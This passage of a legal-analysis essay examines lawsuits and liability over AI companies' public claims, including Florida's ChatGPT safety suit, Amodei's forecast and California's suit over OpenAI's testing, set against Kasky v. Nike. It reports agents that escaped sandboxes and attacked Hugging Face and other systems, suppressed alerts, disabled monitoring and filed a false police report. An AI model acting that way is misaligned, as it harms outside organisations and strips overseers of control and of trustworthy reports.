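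Tesla is still contesting the ruling. In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, it said the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* says Tesla feels the agency has portrayed it as a fraud. No court appears to have ruled on the challenge as of early December.

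### A false number about the present

Investors have been suing over AI more often. The law firm Cooley (2026) counted seven AI-related securities suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first nine months of 2025. Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges, including against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate.

Nate offered one-tap purchases at any online shop. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York alleged that Saniger told investors that AI completed the purchases, with people helping only in unusual cases. They said that the real automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. Nate had raised more than $40 million. The prosecutors have to prove these allegations.

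If Saniger had said that he expected Nate to automate 90 percent of purchases within two years, prosecutors would have had to show that he didn't believe it or had misrepresented his reasons for expecting it. The current automation rate is much easier to check, because somebody can count the orders. A false figure would also make any forecast based on it unreliable. An investor might reasonably believe that a company could go from 80 percent automation to 95 percent in a year, but would want a very different explanation of how it would get there from zero.

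### Dario Amodei's 90 percent

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He said it might be writing essentially all of it in a year. The six months ended in September 2025.

Whether Amodei's forecast came true depends on whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. That is Anthropic's own measure, and the company had not chosen a definition or an outside judge in advance. If "the code" meant all the software being written worldwide, the forecast almost certainly missed its date. Google's chief executive had said in April that well over 30 percent of his company's new code involved programmers accepting AI suggestions, and most companies had adopted the tools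 less eagerly than Google. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI developers, so Amodei was right about the direction and, for companies like his own, roughly right about the pace.

Even a figure for one company can be ambiguous. Suppose an AI system writes 900 lines, a programmer writes 100, and the company then discards 600 of the AI's lines. AI wrote 90 percent of all the code but only 75 percent of what the company kept.

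Nothing suggests that Amodei disbelieved the forecast. An executive who wanted only to impress people would have been safer with a vaguer claim or a later date. Amodei also had some basis for the forecast, since he could see how Anthropic's programmers were using its models. He didn't publish the data behind his estimate, however.

The hardest question is how listeners understood him. Some may have thought he meant that 90 percent of programming jobs were about to disappear, although he also said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. Others probably assumed he meant programmers everywhere. The forecast counts as sincere, but outsiders couldn't inspect its basis, and its wording was broader than the evidence he later gave for it. Because Anthropic sells coding tools, listeners had reason to want that evidence.

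### How far apart sincere forecasters are

Forecasts of human-level AI vary much more. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The group's members gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

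An outside panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the specialist forecasters, assuming that this happens this century.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since beating good professionals in every such occupation is a different milestone from automating AI research. The panel also answered in April and May, before several of the year's largest advances. Even allowing for both, informed people seem to disagree by many years. An early date is therefore weak evidence that an executive is lying to sell a product. The AI Futures Project has no AI model to sell, and its forecasts are among the earliest. But an executive who presents such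 a date as settled gives listeners a false idea of how much experts agree.

### What would make a forecast checkable

Amodei could have made his forecast much easier to judge by adding a few details. For example, he could have given a 70 percent chance that by September 10, 2025, AI would write at least 90 percent of the lines kept in Anthropic's finished software, as counted by an outside auditor. For a claim about the whole industry, he could have named the companies included. He could also have published the current percentage and its recent growth, so others could check whether the trend supported his forecast.

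A stated probability lets people score a forecaster over time. One common method, the Brier score, counts the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. If unsupervised Teslas don't work everywhere by the end of 2027, Musk's 99 percent will score about 0.98, while someone who said 60 percent would score 0.36. If they do work, Musk will score 0.0001 and the other forecaster 0.16. On average, forecasters score best by stating the probability they believe, so the method discourages them from overstating or understating their confidence. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, and the scores are informative only if the forecaster publishes the misses too.

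Some forecasts would reveal product plans. A company could keep such a forecast secret by publishing only its hash, as Anthropic did with its reports on software flaws, and release the text after the deadline. It would also have to say how many forecasts it had hashed. Otherwise, it could hash twenty and release only the ones that came true.

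## Telling customers that ChatGPT is safe: the lawsuits by Florida and eight other states

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over what they had told the public about ChatGPT. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state attorney general's office accused them of marketing the chatbot to everyone, including children, while hiding serious risks. Eight more states sued on October 14. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

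Most of the disputed statements are safety assurances, which are claims that a product, or the way a company develops and tests it, is safe or under control. People can already use ChatGPT, so assurances about it are easier to test than a forecast about 2027, though harder than Anthropic's claim of "20x more usage". The difficulty is that the harms are rare and people disagree about what a company promises when it calls a product "safe".

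### The statements Florida objects to

The first page of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) is a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page. The page describes ChatGPT as "Built with safety in mind", according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). Florida's reply begins "Not so." The rest of its deception case concerns several kinds of statement and one omission.

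| What OpenAI or Altman said | Where | Kind of statement | Florida's main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Parental-controls page | A description of the company's aims | Weak age checks and harm to young users |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | LinkedIn | Safety assurance | The same, and researchers' tests |
| ChatGPT can help people run a farm, price products or manage their health | Advertisements and social media | Product claims, mostly implied | Errors about news, law, tax and medicine |
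| "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman, promoting GPT-5 | A comparison, or puffery | The same errors |
| Nothing about mistakes | The same advertisements | Omission | OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT makes them |

Florida also objects to ChatGPT calling itself "I" and expressing emotion, which the state says falsely suggests human qualities. The law takes the audience into account, and this argument is stronger for a lonely 13-year-old than for most adults, who know they are talking to a machine. The state further accuses OpenAI of overstating its safety testing, which is the main subject of a separate suit by California.

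### Ten legal claims

Florida makes ten claims, and only some of them depend on what OpenAI said. The test for deception is nearly the same as the FTC's, but it refers to the consumer's detriment rather than to materiality. In other claims, Florida alleges that the product itself is unfair, negligently made, defective or a public nuisance. In one of these claims, it accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

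A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of Florida's consumer-protection law. A violation counts as willful even if the company didn't know that its conduct was deceptive but should have. Florida doesn't explain in its complaint how it would count violations, which matters more than the amount per violation. The maximum would be $1 million if a court counted a hundred misleading posts, but $10 billion if it counted a million users who each saw one.

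Florida separately accuses OpenAI of fraud for saying that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. Fraud normally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false and that people relied on it. The state alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Proving only that OpenAI should have known might be enough for a penalty, but it is not enough for fraud.

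### "Safe by default"

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes OpenAI telling parents on LinkedIn that "always-on teen safety protections and additional parental controls are built into ChatGPT". This claim is much more specific than "Built with safety in mind". A parent would reasonably take "always-on" and "by default" to mean that the protections work without the parent doing anything.

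Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, and that the paid version asks users their age but doesn't verify it. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if the family links the teenager's account to a parent's. The state says that even then, ChatGPT alerts parents only in "limited situations", and parents cannot ask to see what their child has told it.

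OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. It also says the version for teenagers reduces their exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content, and that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In January 2026 the company announced software that estimates from people's behavior whether they are under 18 and, if so, applies the teen protections. The software doesn't verify age, but it is more than the "no gatekeeping" that Florida describes.

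The parental controls require a parent to act, so "by default" can be accurate only for the separate teen protections, and that depends on how many teenagers the software recognizes. A 14-year-old who enters a false birthday and gets the adult version doesn't have protections that are always on. Florida could open test accounts to measure how often this happens, and OpenAI presumably has its own figures, but the complaint includes neither test results nor figures from OpenAI.

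Much of the complaint's evidence is older than the protections. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, reported that ChatGPT had given researchers posing as teenagers detailed plans for drug use and extreme diets, usually after a brief warning. The complaint also describes the suicide of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, in April 2025. Both came before the parental controls, so they show why parents would care about an assurance of safety but can't show that a later assurance about new protections was false.

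Florida also misdescribes some of the research it cites. It says that chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month "90% of the time". Andrew Clark, the psychiatrist who ran the study, had put the plan to ten chatbots offering therapy or companionship, and nine supported it. That result is alarming, but it does not mean that ChatGPT would support the plan in nine conversations out of ten. Another study that Florida cites, on teenagers' dependence on AI, analyzed Reddit posts about companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship and role-play.

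OpenAI's figures have similar limits. According to Levy, the company said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. If 95 teenagers used it for 8 minutes a day and five used it for two hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it.

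### What the 45 percent figure measured

To show that ChatGPT is "shockingly unreliable", Florida cites an international study led by the BBC. It says that around 45 percent of questions about world events put to AI chatbots "produce errors and misrepresent news content".

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published the study in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, then graded about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sources, context and whether they separated fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with sources, such as a missing or wrong attribution. Only 20 percent had major accuracy problems.

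The 45 percent is also an average across four products. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, so ChatGPT's rate must have been below 38 percent. The journalists collected the answers in mid-2025, before GPT-5 came out. They did not test recipes, spreadsheets or medical questions, and did not compare the chatbots with what people would have found by searching on their own.

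Serious errors in a fifth of answers would still be a poor record for a news source. But a study of news answers is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT records harvests or diagnoses problems with crops, the uses shown in OpenAI's farming advertisements. Florida's legal examples are closer to a paid professional's use of ChatGPT. Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, with fines including $10,000 in California and $5,000 in New York. The New York fine dates from 2023, when ChatGPT was far less capable and couldn't look up a case.

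The medical evidence is better, though Florida describes it loosely when it says that the AI misdiagnosed people as often as they misdiagnosed themselves. In the study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Some could use one of three AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, while others used whatever they normally would. When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people without them. The users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the models' answers.

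An advertisement that shows someone managing their health with ChatGPT makes a claim about what a person can achieve with it, so a high score by the model when tested on its own would not support that claim. OpenAI would need evidence from ordinary people using the version on sale. Newer models may be better than GPT-4o at asking for missing details.

Florida could have made this part of its case easier by asking what evidence OpenAI had for each advertisement before running it, as the FTC did with DoNotPay. Instead, Florida alleges in its deception claim that OpenAI's statements were false, so it must prove that they were.

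### Is a "Ph.D. level expert" puffery?

Altman's line about GPT-5 is partly an obvious exaggeration, since nobody believes they have scientists in their pocket. The word "expert" is also vague on its own, and Sayyed considered a similar slogan puffery.

"Ph.D. level" is more specific, because people with doctorates can take the same tests as the model. Some results supported Altman. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5 scored above 85 percent, while people with doctorates in the relevant field had scored about 70 percent. If buyers took him to mean that GPT-5 could answer exam questions as well as a specialist, he had good grounds for saying so.

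Many buyers probably took him to mean more than that. People consult an expert because the expert notices what they forgot to mention, admits uncertainty and doesn't invent references. Bean's study suggests that a model can do very well on medical questions and still fail at part of this job. If a significant minority understood the phrase as a promise of dependable advice, that would be enough under the FTC's test.

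A court could reasonably treat the slogan as puffery when it appears next to a joke, but as part of a factual claim when it appears next to posts that encourage people to use ChatGPT for health care. In that setting, the slogan gives people a reason to rely on the answers.

OpenAI also made much more precise claims, such as that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on certain realistic data-science tasks. Florida quotes this claim but offers no evidence against it. If OpenAI ran the test fairly and the result is correct, the claim is probably lawful, even if ChatGPT is bad at other tasks, such as preparing tax returns.

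### The warning under the chat box

Florida says that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also says that OpenAI makes "no effort" to tell the public about the dangers, which is an overstatement. For years, ChatGPT has displayed a line under the text box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." OpenAI's terms of use also tell people not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice.

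Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a seller can break the law by attracting a customer with a deceptive claim, even if the customer learns the truth before buying. Someone who subscribes because of an advertisement and then sees the warning under the chat box learns of the problem after paying. Someone using a free product, though, has lost little by that point and can close the window.

The content of the warning matters at least as much. A lawyer who files invented cases has ignored the notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes", which covers that risk. The same notice would not help a parent who had read that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default. It suggests a wrong date or a bad sum, and few parents would take it to mean that the safety protections might fail.

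In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which a teenager in distress may well have. If this weakness remained when the company advertised "always-on" protections, failing to mention it would be more serious than failing to mention errors in general. The omission would matter much less if OpenAI had fixed the weakness by then.

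Florida also cites OpenAI's own disclosures as proof that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI wrote in a 2023 technical report that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes when people gave it unsafe requests. The report is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger but poor evidence that it hid it, since anyone could read the report. Few parents would have done so, however, and disclosing a risk to researchers does not correct what a company tells families in its advertising.

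### How much harm makes "safe" false?

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and the complaint describes roughly a dozen deaths, attacks and delusions. Some of this harm might have happened without ChatGPT. Such cases can't show that ChatGPT makes the average user less safe, and a product can be safe in the ordinary sense even if a few people come to harm while using it.

The FTC has read the word "safe" more strictly, however. In the Firestone case, it took advertisements for "The Safe Tire" as a promise that every tire was free of defects. Firestone could not guarantee that, because no inspection would catch every defect. OpenAI's wording is more careful, since "helps keep teens safe" does not promise that every teenager will be safe. But a parent could still take "by default" to mean that failures are very rare.

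A safeguard should be judged by how often it works when someone needs it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest model responded as intended in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. If one real conversation in a thousand called for such a response, a 9 percent failure rate in those conversations would amount to only 90 failures per million conversations overall. The real failure rate is probably lower than 9 percent, because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test.

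Both figures would be true, and an advertiser would prefer the first. A smoke alarm that never sounds is right on almost every day, yet it fails in every fire. So a few terrible conversations don't by themselves make OpenAI's assurance false, but a high failure rate among the conversations the assurance was meant to cover would.

A second difficulty is that "safe" can refer to different things. On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, to keep minors off the service and to stop developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, in *Stop calling it safe*). In support, the state cited several incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into or attacked other organizations' computer systems.

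Those incidents are relevant to whether OpenAI can control its models, but much less so to whether a teenager can safely ask ChatGPT about homework. Florida also cited a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The incidents would be more relevant to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", though a company can fail at a mission it sincerely holds.

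### Can Florida hold Altman personally liable?

Florida wants Altman to pay penalties and damages personally. Under the state's consumer-protection law, he isn't liable for the company's deception just because he is chief executive. He must have taken part in it directly or had the authority to control it. Regulators often use this kind of rule against the owners of small companies, who may have written the advertisements themselves. At a company of OpenAI's size, there are many levels of staff between the chief executive and the person who writes a LinkedIn post.

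The complaint alleges that Altman personally decided which ChatGPT features went into production. It also alleges that in 2024 he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, because OpenAI wanted to release it before a rival model from Google. Proving this would help Florida show that he controlled the product and knew about possible problems with it, but the state would still have to connect him to the statements that customers saw. The only claim about ChatGPT's abilities that the complaint attributes to him by name is the one about Ph.D.-level experts.

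More than thirty paragraphs of the complaint describe Altman's earlier career and disputes with colleagues, largely from press reports, including the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss him in 2023 for not being candid with it, which the company reversed within days. Altman has described himself as "an honest and trustworthy business person". Courts generally don't allow past conduct as evidence that a person behaved the same way again, so a jury may never hear much of this. Most of it also concerns what he allegedly told directors, partners and employees, but a consumer-protection case is about what he told consumers. Florida did not name him in its fraud claim.

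### Eight more states, and OpenAI's answer

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia while pretending to be compassionate. Arizona says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents about it. Both states describe what ChatGPT does as well as what OpenAI says about it, and both allege deception. *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, presents the state's case as one about ChatGPT's safety.

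Because the states sued separately, they have several chances to win, and OpenAI could face conflicting orders. One court might allow the phrase "helps keep teens safe" while another requires a warning beside it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That is a reasonable request for new rules on age checks, but a weaker answer to a charge of false advertising, because the existing law already applies to OpenAI's competitors.

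OpenAI first tried to move Florida's case to federal court. It argued that the claim about children's data depended on a federal privacy law, according to an August 2026 report by Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state court does not appear to have ruled on the injunction by early December, and OpenAI does not appear to have asked it to dismiss the case.

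In private lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has made some arguments that it is likely to repeat against the states. It told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also said that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

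These arguments could defeat Florida's claims about defective design and failure to warn, which depend on ChatGPT being a product, but they would do little against the deception claim. Florida's consumer-protection law covers services as well as goods, and the state can seek penalties for a misleading advertisement without proving that it caused anyone's death. OpenAI would therefore still have to justify the words "safe by default" even if it won every argument about the shooting.

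## California's lawsuit over what OpenAI said about its testing

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its testing of models it had not yet released. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Unlike Florida's case, which is about ChatGPT, a product anyone can try, California's is mostly about OpenAI's internal research, which outsiders can't observe. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

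Sellers have long made claims about how they produce things. Eggs marked "cage-free" may taste like any others, and shoppers can't inspect the barn, but the farmer still has to keep the hens out of cages. The FTC has applied the same principle to software. In 2002 it accused Microsoft of overstating the security of Passport, its online sign-in service, even though there was no known break-in. Passport's users had an obvious interest in its security because Microsoft held their personal information. OpenAI's customers had less at stake in its tests, and the best-known victim of a failed test was another company.

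### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and these were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment closed off from outside computers. Hundreds took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, puts the state's figures at about 700 agents and 17,600 hostile actions.

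OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. It says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored weeks of signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.

The state alleges many other failures. It says OpenAI's agents got into databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information, and compromised some of OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing".

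That number comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told it, and the press release gives it as "at least 80". It is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control and how many tests OpenAI ran. An agent that opens one forbidden web page and an agent that attacks another company could each count as one loss of control. But even 80 minor escapes would be awkward for a company that had described its test environment as secure.

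### What OpenAI allegedly told the public

California says OpenAI assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also says the company repeatedly claimed to have appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to keep its models from causing damage outside. The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances rather than quoting OpenAI. The exact wording will matter a great deal, because a statement that OpenAI tests its models in isolated environments would describe a practice without guaranteeing that the models cannot get out.

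"Constant oversight" could mean that a company records everything its agents do, that software raises an alarm when something looks wrong, or that people are watching who can stop a test. OpenAI might consider the phrase accurate if it kept complete records but nobody looked at them until Hugging Face called. Most readers, though, would probably expect somebody to notice an attack that lasted two and a half days.

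In one of the state's more specific allegations, Headwaters Wire reports, the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy for handling severe risks from its models. Failing to follow a policy, like breaking a promise, is not automatically deception. But if people reasonably read the policy as a description of what OpenAI was already doing, it made a claim about the present that could be checked.

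California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately leaves out or removes them in experiments. There can be good reasons to do this, such as finding out what a model can do without them. Such experiments might make it false to say that OpenAI's safeguards applied "throughout development", but they would not falsify a statement only about its released products.

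Some of the state's evidence is also newer than the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is good evidence that the monitoring had weaknesses, but to show that an assurance from the spring was misleading, the state would need to establish that those weaknesses already existed in the spring.

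### Misleading the public and endangering it

The complaint makes two legal claims that could succeed or fail separately. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is unusually broad here because, as under the FTC's test, it covers statements that were likely to deceive people even if OpenAI didn't intend them to. The state can also argue that the testing itself was unfair, whatever OpenAI said about it. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, California's newer law on the risks of advanced AI.

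The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. Traditional examples include blocking a road and polluting a river. California argues that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that the state also fears for power grids, hospitals and banks.

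A company could create a nuisance by running dangerous tests, even if it never mentioned them and so deceived no one. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, would have done the same harm if OpenAI had published nothing about safety. Lying about harmless tests, on the other hand, could deceive a company's customers without creating a nuisance.

The nuisance claim is probably the less predictable of the two, because courts have disagreed about how far the doctrine reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. OpenAI could argue that the known attacks are over and that they injured particular organizations rather than the public. The state answers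 that the testing continues and that almost any computer connected to the internet could be attacked next.

California is asking for a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the profits from the practices it challenges, and civil penalties. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. As in Florida, the total would depend on how the court counted violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, at $1,250 per violation.

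### OpenAI's response

Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also called for industry-wide standards, as he had in his reply to the eight states.

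Other developers have reported similar failures. Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups brought their own case under the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, including a false report that one agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

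If every leading company has this problem, OpenAI can more plausibly argue that its testing was reasonable by the standards of the field. That could help against the nuisance claim, but much less against the claim that it made misleading statements. A company that knew its whole industry was struggling to control agents had more reason to be careful about telling the public that its own were under control.

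The reports Pusateri mentions also came after the attack. They may persuade a judge that OpenAI needs less supervision in the future, but they can't correct what people believed before July.

The two sides disagree about how open OpenAI has been since then. California announced a formal investigation in September, then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says OpenAI mostly handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri says OpenAI engaged "constructively". A judge can settle much of this by comparing what the state asked for with what OpenAI provided.

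### How Nike's replies to its critics became commercial speech

OpenAI may also argue that the First Amendment protects its statements about testing. The amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, but it strongly protects speech on public affairs, including many false statements, because people who feared a penalty for every error would say much less. An assurance about AI testing resembles both kinds of speech, since it can reassure customers and is also part of a public argument about whether AI companies are behaving responsibly.

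The leading California decision on this problem concerns the shoe company Nike. In the mid-1990s, journalists and labor groups accused Nike of relying on factories in Vietnam, China and Indonesia where workers endured low pay, illegal overtime, physical abuse and toxic chemicals. Nike did not own the factories, but it contracted with them and had a code of conduct for them. It denied the accusations in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers earned about double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and were protected from abuse. It also bought newspaper advertisements to publicize a favorable report by Andrew Young, a former US ambassador to the United Nations.

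Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued in 1998, saying that many of these statements were false. Part of his evidence was an audit of a factory in Vietnam that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had done for Nike and that someone had leaked to the press. Kasky did not claim to have bought Nike shoes or lost any money, but at the time California let anyone sue under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. Two lower courts sided with Nike, reasoning that it had been taking part in a public debate.

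In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three. Justice Joyce Kennard's majority opinion set out a test with three parts, for cases where a law against false advertising or other commercial deception applies:

1. The speaker is probably in the business of making, distributing or selling goods or services, or is speaking for someone who is.
2. The intended audience is probably actual or potential customers, or people such as reporters and reviewers who are likely to pass the message on to customers or influence them.
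3. The message makes factual claims about the speaker's own business operations, products or services, and the speaker makes them in order to promote sales or other commercial dealings.

Nike met all three. It sold shoes, and the majority saw its message as a way of selling them. Universities were large buyers of sports gear, and in one of its letters to a newspaper, Nike asked people to remember its record on factory conditions when they shopped. The statements were also about working conditions at factories that made Nike's products, which Nike could check more easily than its critics could. The majority thought that requiring Nike to be accurate about such facts was unlikely to silence it, because it had a strong commercial reason to speak.

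The majority treated Nike's factual claims about its own factories as advertising, even though its letters mixed them with opinions. Nike's opinions about globalization, and about how much responsibility an American company should take for foreign factories, kept their full protection.

Justice Ming Chin, joined in dissent by Justice Marvin Baxter, objected that this handicapped one side of a debate. Nike could be sued for an honest mistake in its reply to critics, who could make the same kind of mistake about its factories with little fear of liability. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, also dissenting, argued that Nike's commercial and political speech were too closely connected to separate, because its labor practices were the public issue and it could hardly discuss that issue without describing them.

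The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the question. That September, Nike settled by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories, for work such as training inspectors and educating workers. No court decided whether Nike's statements were true.

California's courts, including the one in San Francisco where the state sued OpenAI, still have to follow *Kasky*. But the decision interprets the federal Constitution, so OpenAI could eventually ask the US Supreme Court to take up the question that court left open. In 2004, after *Kasky*, California's voters limited private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people and groups that have lost money or property. That requirement applies to the four nonprofits but not to the attorney general.

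Chin's objection may be more persuasive for AI testing than it was for shoes. Nike could send inspectors to a factory to count the fire exits, but an AI developer may sincerely believe that its sandbox is secure and learn otherwise only when a more capable model gets out. If the developer can be penalized for that mistake, it may publish less about its testing, which would leave outsiders with less to examine. However, a careful company can instead describe its safeguards and add that they have failed before and might fail again, and a rule against misleading statements gives companies a reason to include that warning.

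### The same sentence in four places

Suppose an AI company says, "We monitor our test agents around the clock." The statement easily meets the first part of the *Kasky* test, because the company sells AI and its executives speak for it. Whether it meets the other two parts depends on where it appears.

The sentence about monitoring would probably count as commercial speech if it appeared on the company's safety blog. Businesses deciding whether to let the company's agents into their computer systems may read the blog, and so do reporters who write for them. The sentence is a factual claim about the company's operations, much like Nike's claims about its factories. The company could reply that it published the post to inform researchers, which would be more convincing if the post were a technical paper that never mentioned a product. If the next paragraph argued that governments should regulate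 AI testing, the First Amendment would fully protect that paragraph, but not the sentence about monitoring.

A system card is a document published with a new model that describes how the developer tested it, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. A card for a model on sale describes a product to people who are deciding whether to use it, so it would probably meet the test, even though cards often include unflattering results that make them look less like advertisements. Instructions for a medical device also list complications, and the penalties in the pelvic mesh case covered misleading instructions the company had given doctors. The argument is weaker for a report about an experimental model that nobody can buy, unless the company uses the report to promote products it sells.

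An executive's interview is harder to classify. *Kasky* expressly includes reporters in the audience, so speaking through a journalist does not protect the company, but it may be hard to show that the executive spoke to promote sales. An executive who brings up round-the-clock monitoring while announcing a product is plainly promoting the product, but one who mentions it when asked whether AI could escape human control may just be answering the question. Nike was also answering its critics, though, and the majority still found a commercial purpose. A court would probably treat the statement about monitoring as commercial in many interviews, while protecting the executive's views on how dangerous AI might become.

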